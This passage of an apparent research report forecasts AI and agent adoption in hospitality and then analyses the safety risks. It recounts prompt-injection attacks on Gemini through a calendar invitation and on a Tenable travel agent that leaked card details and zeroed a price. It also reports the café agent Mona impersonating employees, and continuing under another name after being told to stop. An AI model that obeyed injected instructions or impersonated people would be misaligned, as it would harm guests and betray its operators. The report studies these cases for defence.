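| ERP software, EU, 2021–2025 | Firms with 10 or more staff | 0.083 | 29 | 2055 |
| Swiss restaurants' web addresses | Restaurants | none | never | never |

The rate for Swiss hotels comes from the logistic equivalent of the Bass curve that Scaglione and Murphy fitted to members of the hotel association, with the same 82% ceiling. Swiss restaurants have no date because their curve levelled off at about 9%. Taco Bell's rate assumes that its voice agent spread from 500 to 890 of about 7,700 restaurants between August 2025 and October 2026.

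Several of the rates depend on the years chosen. Goldschlag quotes census figures showing that 24.6% of employed adults used computers in 1984 and 49.8% in 1997. Stopping in 1993, when the share was 46%, raises k to 0.107 and shortens the wait from 29 years to 23. ERP adoption also slowed. The share of EU firms using it rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, but by only about three in the next two years. Among small firms, which resemble most hotels and restaurants more closely, k was 0.065 between 2023 and 2025. At that rate the sector would need 38 years.

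Goldschlag also quotes figures from the economic historians Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who put electricity at 9% of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 and 53% in 1929, compared with Devine's 25% and 78%. Goldin and Katz probably counted only electricity that factories bought from utilities. Bought power ran 36% of factories' motor capacity in 1909, and 36% of Devine's 25% is 9%. Their series gives a k of 0.12 and a wait of 20 years instead of 17.

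### Problems with the dates

The rows count different things (workers, firms or horsepower), which do not reach 50% at the same time, even within one industry. In hospitality, 30.5% of workers used generative AI at work in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. If that share keeps growing at the recent rate of 0.54, half of the sector's workers will be using it by late 2027, three years before half of its businesses do.

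Restaurant Dive reports that in the National Restaurant Association's 2026 report, 26% of operators said they used AI-related tools in their restaurants. Marketing was the most common use, at 19% of full-service operators and 15% of limited-service ones. Operators who answer a trade association's questions about technology may be more interested in it than most, and "AI-related tools" is a looser phrase than the Census Bureau's. Starting from 26% brings the predicted date forward from late 2030 to early 2028 if use grows at the rate of AI use in American businesses, and from 2043 to 2033 if it grows at the rate of factory electrification. The starting point therefore matters more when growth is slow.

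The calculation applies each growth rate to a sector that might not follow it, and there is too little data on the sector's own history to test this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported that 1.2% of the sector's businesses used AI and 2.3% planned to within six months. Early in 2024 the share using it was 1.3%, so most of the planned growth did not happen on time. If the broader question raised the sector's figure by a factor of 2.6, as it did manufacturing's, then 8% on the new question corresponds to about 3% on the old one, and k since 2023 is about 0.45. That is close to the national rate, but the standard errors for single sectors are as large as the 1.2% figure.

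Retail offers a rough check, since many shops are also small and depend on staff who serve customers in person. The U.S. Census Bureau reported in May 2026 that about 14% of retail businesses used AI and about 17% expected to within six months. If those expectations were right, k for retail is 0.46.

The national rate of 0.50 covers less than eleven months, from November 2025 to early October 2026. The figures listed by Kent Applied imply a k of 0.39 up to mid-April and 0.61 after that. Projecting from the earlier rate gives a date in 2032, and projecting from the later one gives 2030. The older, narrower question gave 0.51 over two years, which supports the 0.50 average.

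The estimates in every row except the one for Swiss hotels depend on the assumption that every business will eventually adopt AI. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* gives national figures from the supplement: 56.2% of businesses did not plan to use AI within six months, and another 22.2% were unsure. Of those without plans, 61.6% thought AI did not apply to them, which is about 35% of all American businesses. If none of them ever adopts AI, the ceiling on adoption is 65%. A curve refitted to that ceiling grows faster at first, which partly offsets the delay, and hospitality reaches 50% in 5.4 years instead of 4.8. If hospitality's own ceiling is 55%, it takes about seven years. If that ceiling is below 50%, hospitality never reaches 50%, however fast AI spreads elsewhere.

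The ceiling on adoption should rise as AI gets better at practical work. For example, a bar owner who sees no use for a chatbot may want an agent that reorders beer.

### The same calculation for agents

Any use of AI is a low bar for adoption, and most adopters in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* use it in only a few business functions. A forecast with a higher bar would estimate when half of the sector's businesses will have an agent that runs at least one task by itself, such as taking orders or changing bookings.

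Nobody publishes a starting figure for AI agents in these businesses, so the nearest substitute is the use of AI for customer orders. Restaurant Dive reports that 26% of restaurants used AI and 6% used it for customer orders, which is a little under a quarter of the AI users. If the same fraction applies to the Census Bureau's lower figure of about 8% for AI use, roughly 2% of businesses had such an agent at the start of 2026. Hotels may differ, and some of the 6% may use software that suggests dishes but leaves the order to the customer.

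| Reference class | Half have an agent, from a 2% start | Half have an agent, from a 6% start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice AI at Taco Bell | 2033 | 2031 |
| US business use of AI | 2033 | 2031 |
| Internet at work | 2039 | 2035 |
| Electric power in factories | 2053 | 2045 |
| ERP software | 2072 | 2059 |

Starting at 2% instead of 8% adds about three years at AI's rate and 17 at ERP's. Businesses may also be unable to buy a suitable agent yet. Each year that an independent restaurant has to wait for one makes its predicted date a year later in every row.

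The upper rows may be too fast for agents. The national rate of 0.50 comes mostly from chat tools, which a firm can start using without changing anything else. Taco Bell's agent does run a task, but a head office chose it for restaurants that already shared one menu and one ordering system. The ERP row may be too slow, because agents can do part of their own installation. The view that agents resemble new workers implies an earlier date than any in the table, within months of a reliable agent going on sale. It has no row because it supplies no growth rate.

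### Whether newer technologies spread faster

People often object that the lower rows are out of date because technologies now spread faster. In a 2010 study, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach each of 166 countries after their invention. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies arrived sooner.

The lag Comin and Hobijn measure ends when a technology first arrives in a country, so it does not show how quickly businesses there adopt it. Comin and the economist Martí Mestieri later found that arrival times in rich and poor countries had converged, while the extent of use had diverged. For hotels, Comin and Hobijn's result suggests that agents will go on sale in most countries within a few years of each other. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly adoption will rise from 8% to 50%.

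Data on household purchases give more direct support. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* measures how long products such as the telephone and the microwave took to spread through American households. The fitted time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If that trend held to 2022, a new product would reach 10% of households in about eight years and 50% in about 12. ChatGPT spread much faster: 10% of Americans were using it weekly in just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

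If adoption follows the household trend, it takes only four years to rise from 10% to 50%, a k of about 0.55, which is close to the rate for American businesses using AI. Counting from ChatGPT's release, hospitality would reach 50% in 2034. If it instead starts from 8% in 2026 and grows at the same rate, it would reach 50% in 2030.

The sample probably exaggerates the acceleration. Epoch AI kept only products that reached 70% of households, and the data stop in 2005, so a product launched in 1985 had 20 years to qualify, while one launched in 1925 had 80. Slow products from recent decades are therefore missing. Epoch AI acknowledges a selection bias but says it does not substantially change the conclusions. When it put the excluded products back, the time needed to reach 10% showed no trend.

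Epoch AI doubts whether consumer electronics are the most informative reference class. A family needs only a socket and some money to start using a microwave, but connecting a hotel's records requires several people to change how they work. Among the business technologies in the first table, the newer ones did not consistently spread faster. Factory electrification grew at 0.14 from 1899, computers at work at 0.086 from 1984 and ERP at 0.083 in the 2020s. The internet at work, web addresses and AI spread quickly, and a business could start using them without reorganising. Social media spread among American adults at a similar speed to business AI, from 5% in 2005 to more than 40% in 2010, according to Goldschlag.

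The amount of change a technology requires predicts how fast it spreads better than its date of invention does. A forecaster can give less weight to the slow business technologies when predicting the spread of chatbots, because a chatbot requires little change. This is harder to justify for an agent with authority over refunds.

### Features that predict speed

Economists and sociologists have studied why some technologies spread faster than others. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the United States, giving each area its own starting date, growth rate and ceiling. Farmers switched faster, and more of them eventually switched, in areas where the extra yield was worth more. The starting date depended largely on seed companies, which first bred varieties for the areas where they could sell the most.

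Griliches's results suggest separate adoption curves for chains and independents in hospitality. Software companies will first build agents for the big brands' reservation systems, because one contract covers thousands of hotels. Independent hotels will start later, and their adoption may rise more slowly if agents save each of them less money.

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers listed five attributes that affect how quickly an innovation is adopted: its advantage over what it replaces, its fit with existing habits and systems, its complexity, how easily people can try it on a small scale, and how easily others can see the results. A web address did well on most of these for a Swiss hotel in 1998 because it was cheap and simple, didn't change the front desk's work, and was visible to competitors. ERP did badly, especially because it was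 complex and hard to try on a small scale.

By the criteria on Rogers's list, a chatbot for drafting menus is close to the web address. An agent that changes bookings falls between the web address and ERP. It has to fit the hotel's records, as ERP does, but the hotel can try it on one task first. Other hoteliers cannot easily see whether it works, because a well-handled booking looks the same whether an agent or an employee handled it.

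Such ratings are easily biased. Someone who knows that ERP spread slowly will tend to call it complex, and someone who expects agents to spread quickly will find them easy to try. Rating the technologies before looking up their growth rates would reduce this bias, though few people could now rate the internet without already knowing how it spread.

### Testing a reference class on past cases

Researchers have tested forecasts of company sales in ways they have not tested forecasts of diffusion. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) uses records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. It forecasts each firm's growth from the growth of earlier firms that resembled it on a single measure, such as size or profit margin. Each firm therefore has its own reference class and sits near the middle of it, whereas it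 might fall at the edge of a ready-made group.

Theising and colleagues judged ways of choosing classes by checking where each firm's actual growth fell within its class. If the classes are good, about a tenth of firms should land in the lowest tenth of their class, a tenth in the next, and so on. Too many firms at the two ends would mean the classes were too narrow to capture the real uncertainty. Past operating margins were a particularly good basis for choosing classes.

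Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, matched firms on several measures at once and required at least 20 members in each class, so that no class was too small to be informative. Condensing many measures into a few composite ones improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon.

Seven technologies fall well short of Theising's minimum of 20, but Eurostat's data on the use of websites, cloud services, ERP and other software, by country and industry, provide hundreds of adoption paths. A researcher could hide the later years of each path, predict them from similar paths, and see whether adoption by hotels follows that of other hotels, firms of the same size or firms in the same country.

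A much cruder test is possible now, using the share of American businesses that use AI in producing goods or services. That share was 3.7% in September 2023. The typical growth rate of the five older technologies in the first table, leaving out the Swiss restaurants, is about 0.19 (their geometric mean). At that rate, a forecaster would have predicted a share of 5.4% by October 2025. One standard deviation either side, measured on the logarithm of k, gives a range from 4.3% to 10.4%. The actual figure was 10%, far above the central forecast but just inside the range. The test is imperfect because the ERP rate includes data from after 2023, and it is only one case.

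Future readings for hospitality will test the classes again. The sector was at 8% in January 2026. By January 2028 it should be at about 10% if it follows factory power, 14% if it follows the internet at work, 19% if it follows American business use of AI, and 35% if it follows Swiss hotels' web addresses. With standard errors of one to three points, a single reading might not distinguish factory power from the internet at work, but an average of several would.

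### Combining the classes

The predicted wait depends on the method of averaging. The mean of the seven growth rates in the first table is 0.37, which gives a wait of about seven years. The mean of the seven waiting times is nearly 14 years. Averaging the logarithms of the rates gives a wait of between nine and ten years. This last method is the most defensible because it treats a rate twice the middle value and a rate half of it as equally far from the middle, and it gives the same answer whether one averages rates or waits.

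The classes are not equally relevant, so equal weights are hard to defend. To forecast any use of AI, a forecaster might give half the weight to American businesses' own record with AI, a fifth to the internet at work and a tenth to hotel web addresses. Factory power, computers and ERP could share the remaining fifth. This forecast leaves out Taco Bell because its figures concern agents. The weighted k is 0.35, and half of the sector would be using AI by about the beginning of 2033.

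These weights are a judgment, but the date depends little on them. If AI's own record gets 70% and the other weights shrink in proportion, the date moves forward by only a year. Dropping the record and doubling the other weights gives a k of 0.24 and a date in 2036.

The range around the date should reflect how much the classes differ. In the first table, one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is a factor of about 2.6, which turns a seven-year wait into a range from late 2028 to early 2044. If hospitality resembles a random draw from such technologies, the date has about a two-in-three chance of falling in that range. Kahneman and Tversky's formula would justify a narrower range only for someone whose earlier forecasts had shown insight into hospitality.

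The date and range don't yet account for the possibility that adoption levels off below 50%. Suppose the forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI use never reaches half of the sector. The even-odds date is then the point by which 62.5% of the futures that do reach half have done so, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. With the same spread, that moves the date from 2033 to the middle of 2035, a bigger shift than any reasonable change in the weights would cause.

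### Published forecasts

Businesses' own expectations are the most thoroughly checked forecasts of AI adoption. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Growth then exceeded expectations for a time. By late 2025 expectations were close to the outcome, with just over 20% of firms expecting to use AI within six months and just over 21% doing so. The paper's interpretation is that firms are learning to judge what AI can do for them, though confirming the trend will take more data.

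Six months is too short to tell the reference classes apart, and some groups of firms made large errors in their own predictions. WeWork found that firms with 100 to 249 employees fell 8.7 percentage points short of their January 2026 predictions. Across all firms, expected growth over the next six months also fell, from 4.7 points in January to 2.8 in July, which converts to growth rates of 0.59 and 0.32. A forecaster who relied on these rates would have moved the date for hospitality by more than three years between January and July.

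Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to Ramp's corporate card data to make a longer forecast. Around mid-2025, when close to 40% of businesses were paying for AI, the curve predicted roughly 80% by 2028. The share had passed half by September 2026, which is consistent with the forecast. The curve's growth rate is between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on which month of 2028 it reaches 80%, and this is roughly the rate in the Census Bureau's figures. But a curve that starts from the Bureau's 25% and grows at 0.5 reaches only about 43% in mid-2028. Almost all of the gap between 43% and 80% comes from the different starting levels.

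Experts who forecast depth of use expect slower growth. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI specialists gave a median forecast that generative AI would assist about 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That implies a k of just under 0.3, about the same as for the internet at work and a little over half the rate at which firms have adopted AI.

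Business leaders also expect modest effects. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts give no reason to expect that agents will have taken over much of the work by 2029, although executives may be no better at foreseeing a sudden change than the early users who overestimated AI in 2023.

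These forecasts all cover the whole economy, and hospitality is among the slowest sectors to adopt. The forecasts of first use are close to the upper rows of the first table, and the forecast of working hours matches the middle rows. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that transformation will take decades is close to the lower rows, but it concerns changes in how organisations work. If half of hospitality businesses used a chatbot by 2031 but few had reorganised by 2045, that would fit both their view and the forecasts of first use.

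## What the timing means for safety

Most surveys count a café as an adopter if its owner drafts the menu with a chatbot, but little harm can come of that use. Safety-relevant deployments are a much smaller group, in which an AI system's error, manipulation or misbehaviour could cause serious harm because of what the system can access or because so many copies of it are running. In hotels and restaurants, these are mainly agents that read messages from strangers, hold guests' records and card details, control doors or prices, or run as the same system at thousands of sites.

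### Messages from strangers

Hotels have to answer strangers, and criminals already exploit this. In *Usable Security at Luxury Hotels* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier describes attackers who used a fake booking request to get into a reservations inbox. They copied the genuine refund requests they found there and got fraudulent ones approved. Schneier argues that telling staff not to click on links cannot work when their job is to answer strangers' emails, and that a guest-first culture punishes staff who hesitate.

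An agent in the same job would also be vulnerable to prompt injection. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of input, so a carefully worded email can work as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text where the agent will read it later.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) tested the indirect form on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in a home with connected appliances. The researchers hid an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about the day's meetings, the assistant read the title, which told it to switch on the boiler once the user typed "thank you". The user did, and the boiler came on. Another invitation made the assistant open a window. Google added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

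Hotels are open to similar attacks. Many booking sites let guests type a special request, and an agent that prepares for the next day's arrivals would read all of them. An attacker could send the agent instructions just by making a booking, without fooling anyone at the front desk. In August 2026, criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack on AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

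### Guest records and card details

The security company Tenable built an AI agent that sells holidays, using a Microsoft product that lets office staff make agents without writing code. It gave the agent restrictive instructions and a list of invented customers. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how its researchers then attacked the agent. The agent refused a direct question about its abilities but answered when the researchers worded the question as part of its instructions. They then asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details for all three. The designers had chosen a function that fetches one record at a time so that customers would see only their own booking, but the agent ran it three times.

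Tenable sells security products and designed the agent it tested, so the test shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it would happen in hotels.

In June 2025 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined Olivia, a chatbot that screens job applicants for McDonald's. They first tried prompt injection, which failed, according to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*. They then found a login page for employees of the chatbot's supplier, Paradox.ai, and got in with the password "123456". Krebs on Security (2025) reports that this exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Paradox.ai said that the account had not been used since 2019, that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing applicants' information, and that nobody else had got in.

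Booking records are valuable to criminals because they make a fraud convincing. *When Hotel Scams Know Your Booking*, by Gen, the company that makes Norton antivirus, identifies 350 hotels and other accommodations in 50 countries whose guests received fraudulent payment requests with details of their real bookings. Gen estimates that these places host about six million stays a year, but stresses that this counts possible targets, not victims. In June 2026, *Week 22* (2026), from the Swiss government's cyber security centre (NCSC), also reported more WhatsApp fraud based on real hotel bookings.

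The criminals often start with the hotel's staff. Okta (2025), a company that sells login systems, tracked fake login pages that impersonated at least 13 suppliers to hotels and holiday rentals. In an earlier report, Gen describes criminals who stole staff passwords, logged in to the hotel's management software and used it to write to guests. In April 2026, Booking.com warned customers that outsiders had accessed their reservations. The intruders appeared to have got in through its partner hotels, according to Malwarebytes' *Booking.com breach gives scammers what they need to target guests* (2026).

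None of these frauds required the hotel to use AI. An agent with a receptionist's access would give the same criminals a second way in, which they could try at any hour and at every hotel that used the agent.

### Doors, prices and an agent's own decisions

There is no well-documented case of an attacker using an AI agent to open a hotel room. The nearest precedent involved ordinary software. In 2024 Carroll, Lennert Wouters and other researchers showed they could open several models of Saflok keycard lock almost instantly. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) reports that one manufacturer had installed these locks on three million doors at 13,000 properties in 131 countries. An agent that can extend a key card for a late checkout can also give the wrong person access, so a hotel that gives an agent this power should secure it as carefully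 as its locks.

Prices are easier to manipulate. Tenable let its agent edit reservations so that customers could change their dates, but the same permission covered the price. A short instruction cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This would hurt the hotel more than its guests, but guests could suffer if thousands of hotels used the same agent and it raised prices with demand on the night of a flood or a wildfire.

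An agent can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, gave an agent called Mona control of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired the staff, managed the accounts and set the menu prices, according to Business Today (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists its mistakes, which included ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and missing its main wholesaler's deadlines five times. Most of these mistakes cost little. More seriously, Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a person sooner. After the company told it to stop, it signed as another employee.

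Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that such agents now run real businesses without any human decision-maker. The café does not quite fit that description, since Andon Labs employed the workers and intervened over the emails. Andon Labs calls the café a controlled test meant to reveal failures before agents operate without oversight, and the emails were useful for that purpose. They suggest that an instruction may not be enough to prevent misconduct, and that removing the agent's ability to send the email is more reliable.

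### One supplier at thousands of sites

Adversa AI, another security company, reports in *McDonald’s AI Hiring chatbot Olivia by Paradox.ai Security Incident* (2025) that Olivia screened applicants for about 90% of McDonald's restaurants, which number more than 40,000. One forgotten password was therefore a weakness for nearly the whole chain, and franchisees who had never heard of Paradox.ai's test account could do nothing about it. Also in June 2025, malware stole passwords from the computer of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam. Krebs on Security found that the developer had once used the same seven-digit password for several large customers' accounts, including those of Pepsi and Lockheed Martin.

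A shared supplier can also cause a failure by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals on several continents. No agent has yet failed at thousands of hotels or restaurants at once, but few agents are used at that many.

Sharing a supplier has advantages too. Large suppliers can afford specialists that a family hotel cannot, and Olivia's resistance to prompt injection suggests that Paradox.ai had done careful work on at least that problem. Suppliers of online software can also fix a fault for all customers at once. By contrast, technicians had to update every Saflok hotel lock separately. The manufacturer began releasing a fix in November 2023, more than a year after the researchers found the flaw, and by March 2024 technicians had updated or replaced only 36% of the locks,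 according to Dark Reading's *Millions of Hotel Rooms Worldwide Vulnerable to Door Lock Exploit*.

### Why the share of adopters gives the wrong date

Suppose two countries have 10,000 hotels each. In the first, 6,000 hotels use AI to write advertisements, and none gives it access to bookings. In the second, only 500 hotels use AI, but they all run the same agent, which can refund up to €200 without approval. A survey would find 60% adoption in the first country and 5% in the second. If a criminal found wording that made the agent issue refunds, and obtained 20 refunds of €200 from each hotel in one night, the second country's hotels would lose €2 million and the first country's would lose nothing.

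The size of the loss depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can refund only €20 without approval, the hotels lose €200,000. If a person has to approve every refund after the fifth in a night, the hotels lose €500,000 even at the higher limit.

The number of suppliers determines how the loss is spread over the years. Suppose ten suppliers each serve 50 of the 500 hotels, and each supplier has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that costs its customers €4,000 per hotel. The average loss is €200,000 a year, the same as with one supplier for all 500. But with one supplier, a €2 million loss would happen once a decade on average, which would almost never happen with ten independent suppliers. If all ten built their agents on the same AI model, though, one attack might work on all of them, and having ten suppliers would give little protection.

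Exposure can also grow much faster than an adoption curve implies. Suppose 2% of hotels have an agent with authority over bookings, and a supplier then adds one in an update to the management software that another 13% use. The share rises to 15% in a day. The same rise would take more than four years at the growth rate of AI use by American businesses, and 26 years at the rate of ERP software.

The date that matters for safety is therefore when a large chain or software supplier first gives agents authority over money, guest records or doors. This could happen many years before half of the sector has an agent. McDonald's plans to start installing its ordering agent across the United States in 2027, when most independent restaurants may still use no AI. Taking orders is one of the less dangerous jobs, though. Business surveys could track agents' authority better by asking firms which supplier's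 system they use and what it can change without approval.

### Attackers' own timetable

Criminals can adopt AI without a brand's consent or a new staff rota. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and that the FBI had warned about Artex, one of the tools, which both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using.

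The official reports describe attackers using old methods faster and more cheaply. The NCSC found that the attackers' tools exploited no new kinds of weakness. The tools searched quickly and exhaustively, cost little to run, and could find within minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They were also easy to detect, and standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC gave no count of attacks, so its statement is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

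Misuse began before that autumn. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk attackers now stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems, and no longer for their technical skill. The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught.

In September, David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, gave a reason for attackers' speed, drawing on a researcher's maxim that all of an attacker's problems are technical. If AI made technical work 20 times faster, an attacker with 50 weeks of purely technical work would finish in two and a half weeks. A hotel group with the same speedup would still have to wait for its owners, brand and insurer to agree.

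Hotels and restaurants are exposed to cyberattacks whether or not they use AI. In October 2026 intruders took about 11.18 million records of app members from Burger King's Japanese operator, according to News On Japan's *Burger King Reports Data Leak Affecting 11.18 Million Members*. The theft is not evidence of an attack by AI, but it shows how much data a restaurant chain can lose through an ordinary app. A forecast that agents will reach most restaurants in 2050 would not reduce that risk.

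### What could be ready by each date

Half of the sector would have an agent that runs a task by itself by roughly the early 2030s, by the late 2030s, or only after 2045, depending on the reference class. Whether protections will exist by then depends on how long each one takes to build.

Security standards can take a few years to come fully into force. The payment card industry's current standard, which applies to any hotel that takes cards, was published in 2022, and its last requirements became compulsory in 2025. Work on standards for AI in hotels has barely begun. Hospitality Net's *AI Hospitality Alliance Announces Founding Partners* (2026) reports that 12 founding partners, including suppliers of hotel management software, joined in June to work on education, governance and technical standards, with a 12-month plan. Passing an audit also doesn't guarantee security. Paradox.ai had passed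 audits for two demanding standards in 2019, but its yearly security tests still missed the account with the password "123456".

Hospitality Net's *Cybersecurity in hospitality* reports that the hotel software company Mews already offers its customers passkeys free of charge. Passkeys tie a login to a person's device, so a fake login page cannot capture it. Aaron Ownbey, an engineering executive at Mews's competitor Cloudbeds, wants the whole industry to adopt logins of this kind and train front-desk staff better, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026).

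Hotels can start training staff now, but they lose the benefit as those staff leave. If 3.5% of a hotel's staff leave every month, and all are equally likely to leave, only about 65% of the people it trains in January are still there the following January. Hotels therefore have to repeat the training every year, whether agents arrive in 2031 or 2060. In one survey, 48% of hotel technology and security executives lacked confidence that their staff could recognise and respond to sophisticated attacks, according to Hospitality Net's *Social Engineering at the Front Desk*.

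Insurers need a record of claims before they can price a risk well, and for agents they have almost none. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A hotel with such a clause in its policy could be covered for a receptionist's mistake but not for an agent's. A few specialists do insure against AI errors, including Armilla, which began selling cover for chatbots' errors through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025.

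Legislation is slowest. The EU's data protection law took more than six years to go from proposal in 2012 to enforcement in 2018. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with the main duties for high-risk systems due in August 2026. In late 2025 it proposed postponing those duties to as late as December 2027. At that pace, a law proposed in 2027 would bind hotels in about 2033.

The table applies these durations to the three dates. Its entries are judgments, and they assume that work starts soon.

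| Protection | Half have agents in the early 2030s | In the late 2030s | After 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security standards | A first version, which many small hotels do not yet follow | Built into most new hotel software | Most of today's equipment replaced |
| Insurance | Narrow or expensive cover, based on a few years of claims | Ordinary prices for common losses | Routine, if insurers see enough claims |
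| Staff training | Possible now, with yearly repeats | The same | The same |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary, unless governments act by about 2028 | Several years of reports to learn from | A long record |
| New laws on businesses that use AI | Only just in force | In force, with a first revision | Several revisions |

Hotels would have little spare time to prepare if agents became widespread in the early 2030s, but plenty if the later dates are right. On any of these timetables, though, a large supplier could create wide exposure before 2030, when hotels would have only the protections that exist already.

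### Laws that bind the businesses using AI

Existing law already puts duties on hotels and restaurants, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with agents.

| Law | Who has duties | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Businesses that handle personal data | Secure guest records, and usually a report to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach | An agent that pays false refunds without revealing data |
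| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and business users | Human oversight, monitoring and logs for AI used in areas such as hiring | Booking agents, refunds and ordinary pricing |
| New York State's algorithmic pricing law | Businesses that sell to consumers | A notice when software uses personal data to set a price | Whether the software is secure |
| New York City's law on hiring tools | Employers | A yearly bias audit of software that largely decides who gets an interview or a job | Security of applicants' data |
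| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most powerful models | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Businesses that only use AI |

Under the AI Act, a restaurant in Paris that used a chatbot like Olivia to select staff would have more duties than one whose agent could refund any customer. The act's list of high-risk uses reflects reasonable worries about unfair treatment and fundamental rights, but it is a poor match for the deployments most open to manipulation. Since 2025 the act has also required businesses to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it adequately, though the Commission has proposed softening this duty.

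General law fills some of the gap. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot misled, and a hotel whose agent gives out card details would have to answer to its regulator and its bank. The UK's NCSC has published guidance on the controls organisations need to deploy agents safely, according to *AI Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), but the guidance is not binding.

The clearest gap is in incident reporting. Restaurant chains do report data breaches. McDonald's Japan, for example, disclosed one in November 2026 after an intruder reached its app's database (Antoniuk, 2026, *McDonald's Japan discloses breach exposing customer purchase and location data*). But a hotel that discovers its agent can be persuaded to unlock rooms usually has no duty to tell other hotels that use the same agent. The OECD collects reports of AI incidents, such as *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of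 Applicants' Data* (2025), but incidents that don't make the news are unlikely to appear there.

Split ownership makes all of these duties harder to enforce. In the luxury hotel case, Schneier's main concern was that the owner, operator and brand shared responsibility for security, which left nobody accountable and made it convenient to blame the staff. An agent would add two more parties, its supplier and the developer of the underlying model. A rule that named one party as responsible for each permission would help more than a general duty on "the hotel".

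### Three views on what to do first

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, so they conclude that society will have time to adapt. They favour resilience, the ability to notice, limit and recover from harm, over drastic measures such as restricting who may have powerful models. The hotel evidence supports much of this. Tighter permissions would have stopped Tenable from getting a free holiday, and ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the attacks the NCSC saw. If hotels introduce agents one task at a time, they can learn from mistakes with late checkouts before letting agents handle refunds.

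Slow diffusion is a drawback for this view because it also delays defences. An owner, manager and brand that take years to agree on an agent will also take years to agree on better locks. Four months after a fix for Saflok locks appeared, technicians had reached barely a third of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy does not depend on waiting, since somebody still has to build resilience, but readers could easily take "decades" as a reason to start later.

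People who want to prepare early worry that adoption could happen faster than adaptation. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote in 2025 about "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a dangerous capability first appears in a leading model and when it reaches cheap models that anyone can run. She argued that governments should use this time to build defences, because they can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it for long. The NCSC has observed that attackers are already using cheap, capable open models, which suggests that some of these buffers have run out.

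Preparing early can mean writing the wrong rules. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act came out before ChatGPT and contained no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. Rules written now for hotel agents might cover the wrong tasks, or burden a ten-room inn with paperwork meant for a chain. Early action therefore makes most sense for measures that would be worth having anyway, such as passkeys, refund limits and a way for hotels to warn each other.

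A third group thinks the most serious risks will arise first inside AI companies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its release, because its developer may use it internally or someone may steal it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the decisive events take place in a company that uses its best models to speed up its own research. On this view, predicting exactly when hotels will adopt agents would teach a forecaster almost nothing about the main danger.

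Some recent evidence supports this view. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most of these cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents did not depend on hotels adopting AI. California's SB 53 partly addresses the concern by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

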